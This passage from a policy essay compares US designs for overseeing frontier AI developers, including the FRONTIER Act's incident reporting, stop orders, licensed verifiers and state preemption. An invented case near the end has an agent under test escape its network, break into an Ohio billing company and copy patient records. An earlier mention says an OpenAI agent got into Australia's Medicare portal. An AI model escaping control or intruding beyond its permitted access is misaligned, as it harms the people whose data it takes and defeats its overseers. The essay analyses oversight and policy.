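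FINRA has thousands of members, so it can offend one with little risk to its budget. An AI body funded equally by six developers would depend on each for about 17% of its budget. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Jack Clark of Anthropic praised the plan. Their support may mean that the plan is sensible, or that none of them expects it to burden their company. Critics worry about a different kind of capture, in which the biggest companies can easily meet demanding certification requirements that start-ups cannot afford.

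OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in June 2026, and Altman also proposed an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would use access to models and markets as leverage over countries. It would divide responsibility between governments, which none of the seven designs does. The forum might have given OpenAI somewhere to report that its agent had gotten into the Australian Medicare portal.

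A lead agency would suit a country where many agencies already have partial powers, because Congress would not have to transfer those powers. ARI suggests that the Commerce Department could lead the testing, with help from other departments. But a lead agency that can only call meetings depends on others to act, as President Obama's working group on chemical plants did.

Dividing the work by function can separate investigation from punishment, which may make people more candid, as in aviation. But each handover between bodies takes time, and AI incidents can develop quickly.

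Dividing responsibility by hazard lets experts handle the risks they know. ARI lists five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. Existing agencies know a good deal about weapons and cyberattacks, but none has much experience with automated AI research or models that escape control. Congress would have to create a new agency for these risks or leave them to whichever existing agency volunteered.

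Private verifiers are an older idea. In 2019 Clark and the legal scholar Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licenses competing private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from them. In 2025 Ball proposed a voluntary version that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight. Private firms can hire quickly and change their methods without a new regulation. The danger is that a developer will choose the verifier that gives it the least trouble.

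### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Divided responsibility is also a problem within Congress, where some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

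The FRONTIER Act combines a model test with company tests. The money thresholds apply to the previous three years.

| Type of company | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; hire an outside auditor every year; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
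| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

The spending tests follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, but they apply only to companies that have passed the computing test. The bill counts the computing used for fine-tuning and later training, which resolves one of their questions. It doesn't count the computing a model uses to reason once it is running. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models built with less computing.

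The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. This official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. Unlike California's definition of a critical safety incident, the bill's includes "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is killed or injured. The Medicare portal case might therefore have qualified. But OpenAI would have reported it to the Commerce Department, and the bill would not have required either of them to tell Australia.

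If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could order the company to stop developing, releasing or using it. The risk would have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Normally the company would get a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step in an emergency. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with fresh findings.

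A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. In 2026, Anthropic was signing computing agreements worth about that much every ten minutes. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years, which is the more serious threat.

For ordinary violations, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million a day and ask a court to make the company comply. Since a large developer must follow its own framework, a court could order it to restore safeguards it had promised there. This gives the government an option between a fine and a shutdown, which the export controls it used in June 2026 did not offer.

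The stop order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would settle which federal official is in charge and prevent another improvised ban on the same grounds, though an export control with a different justification might still be allowed. It would also leave no federal backup for the most serious decision in the bill. A Commerce Secretary who did not want to slow an American company in a race with China could decline to act.

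Most of the bill divides work by function, but it assigns nobody to work out what went wrong after an incident and publish the lessons, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment after an incident, and would give Congress anonymised summaries each year. The bill also doesn't protect employees who report dangers, though it lets any member of the public send the Under Secretary a confidential report.

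### Who decides whether a safety plan is good enough?

ARI distinguishes compliance checks, which determine whether a developer follows its own safety framework, from adequacy checks, which determine whether the framework is good enough. Private firms could eventually do some of the compliance checks, because they would be comparing conduct with a fixed text. Judging adequacy involves deciding how much danger the public should accept, and ARI would never let the government delegate that judgment.

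The FRONTIER Act gives much of that decision to the verifiers. They have to assess whether a developer's measures are adequate, and the bill calls measures adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would in effect weigh the benefits of a model against the chance that it kills a large number of people. The government would set minimum standards, approve the verifier's methods in advance and have access to its evidence, but it would not normally examine the developer directly.

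Verifiers must report at least every six months, and the government receives each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer cannot negotiate a softer version first. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the victims prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it means that a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence.

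ARI warns against a market of verifiers "that enjoys immunity from its own negligent conduct". It would give verifiers limited legal protection, and only while government examiners were checking the same risks. At first, government teams would do all the examinations, with a standing team for each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. Private verifiers could then join, and later take over most compliance checks, but only for risks where officials had certified that enough qualified firms existed. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Each risk would have two verifiers, one of them assigned by the government.

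These precautions address the capture problem better than the bill does, but the government would have to hire many more examiners than the Commerce Department's small testing centre employs. ARI acknowledges that its plan would need dedicated funding and special hiring powers, and without them its standing teams could not operate. The bill is easier to start with few officials, which may be one reason it relies on private firms.

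ARI would also require information that no other scheme described here does. Every quarter, developers would tell the government confidentially how much of their AI research they had automated and how much of that work a person had reviewed. They would report any big change within four business days. ARI would never punish a company merely for a truthful disclosure. A similar rule would make the plant manager in the earlier example less likely to be fined for admitting a dust problem.

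### Can a state ask for more?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The bill does not define "new", so lawyers could argue about whether California can keep enforcing its existing law.

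The effect on future laws is clearer. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House called it "an unfixable bill", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar both duties but not the bill's child protection plan.

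An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall. The July bill limited the ban to three subjects but gave it no end date. In December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, was still objecting to a three-year ban, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date.

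On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a revised outline that changes the ban to floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, wants one national standard. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few safety rules for a handful of very rich companies would cost.

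CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a better argument in the December debate that Keith reported. He pointed to states that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Contradictory rules like these are a real problem that a company can't solve by being more careful. But the FRONTIER Act would leave age verification to the states, so even the July version would not solve this problem. For safety plans and incident reports, a developer can usually follow the strictest state's rule everywhere.

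The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed each attempt to override state laws without Congress. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted, EPIC replied that the commission had no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's president, Alan Butler, told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts strike down only state rules that directly conflict with federal ones.

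If federal law sets a floor, somebody has to decide which state laws are above it. Suppose federal law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident and a state gives it 24. The state's rule looks more protective, but a company may know very little about an incident after one day. It is harder still to compare a federal verifier who reports twice a year with an Illinois auditor who comes once a year but looks at different things. ARI proposes that following the federal rule should satisfy a state's rule only if the federal one covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. That helps, but a court would probably have to apply the test to one state law after another. OSHA avoids some of this litigation by deciding whether each state plan is at least as effective as its own programme. A federal AI agency could do the same, though it would then be judging laws that states might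 have passed because they thought the agency was too weak.

States also have a part in enforcement. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), writing about the June draft, argued that a single standard with several enforcers keeps the federal government from being a "single point of failure". Under the July bill, state attorneys general who sign up would receive the incident reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal law. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop. Unlike in the Harmon case, where a strict federal agency came in after a lenient state, a lenient federal lawsuit could block a strict state, and a weak settlement might end the matter.

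### One incident under each design

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A developer is testing an unreleased agent with its safeguards switched off. On Monday the agent escapes from the test network, breaks into an Ohio company that handles hospital bills, and copies the records of 40,000 patients. It gets in through a previously unknown flaw in software that many banks also run. Nobody is hurt. The developer's engineers notice odd traffic on Tuesday but do not understand it until Friday.

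The case concerns national security because of the banks, consumer protection because of the patients, and state law because states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. The table assumes that the developer is honest and follows the rules, and that the only laws that apply are those each design provides.

| Design | Who learns first outside the company | Who can stop the test | What falls between bodies |
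|---|---|---|---|
| One federal agency | The agency, if developers must report incidents | The agency, if its power covers internal tests as well as releases | The patients, if the agency deals only with dangerous models |
| Industry-funded body | The body, if the developer has joined | Nobody, while reviews are voluntary | The billing company, which has no connection with the body |
| Lead agency | The lead agency | Whichever agency has the power, after consultation | Whatever the lead agency thinks too minor to pass on |
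| Division by function | The testers or the investigators | The enforcement body | Facts that investigators received in confidence |
| Division by hazard | The cyber agency | The cyber agency | The weak test network, which could let out a different danger next time |
| Licensed private verifiers | The verifier, perhaps before Friday | The government, if the verifier refers the case | An intrusion too small to count as a catastrophe |
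| Federal floor | A federal body, and any state with its own reporting rule | The federal body | People in states without stricter laws |

Division by hazard gives the fastest expert response to the bank software, because the cyber agency would recognise the flaw's importance at once. But that agency might close the case once the banks had fixed their software, even though the real fault was in the developer's test network. The next agent to escape might know about pathogens, and the biological agency would have had no reason to read the report. Ball and Ramakrishnan's pair of models exposes the same weakness.

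A lead agency could connect the two only if it made more use of the report than officials in West, Texas, made of the fertilizer company's inventory.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Lawyers could argue that the 72 hours began on Tuesday, when the engineers saw the traffic, or on Friday, when they understood it, so the deadline would be either Friday or the following Monday. Ohio's attorney general would see the report only if Ohio had signed up.

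The verifier might learn earlier if it was watching the company's systems. If it decided that its last favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to send a new report. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could stop the test only by finding such a risk. The theft of 40,000 billing records would not be enough. The flaw in the banks' software might be enough if the agent could plausibly use it to cause $1 billion in damage, but an official would have to judge this within days. Otherwise, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the developer's framework, if the developer had promised to isolate its tests.

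ARI's emergency power would be easier to use than the bill's, because it requires evidence of "severe harm" without setting a number of deaths. Its orders would also be shorter, lapsing after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, compared with up to 45 days under the bill. This would better protect a company from a mistaken or political order, but the government would have to explain the agent's behaviour to a judge within three days, and the developer's own engineers had needed four.

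The FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions, but only after the same finding of imminent catastrophe that a complete halt requires. Congress could make either version cover smaller incidents by letting officials order limited steps on weaker evidence.

None of the designs, as their supporters describe them, clearly requires anybody to tell the billing company about the theft. State law may require the company to notify the patients, but the company cannot do that until it learns of the theft. The banks have the same problem with their software. Congress could add to any of the seven designs a duty to warn the owners of affected systems. The deadline could be shorter than the one for the full report, since a warning needs only the name of the system and the time of the intrusion.
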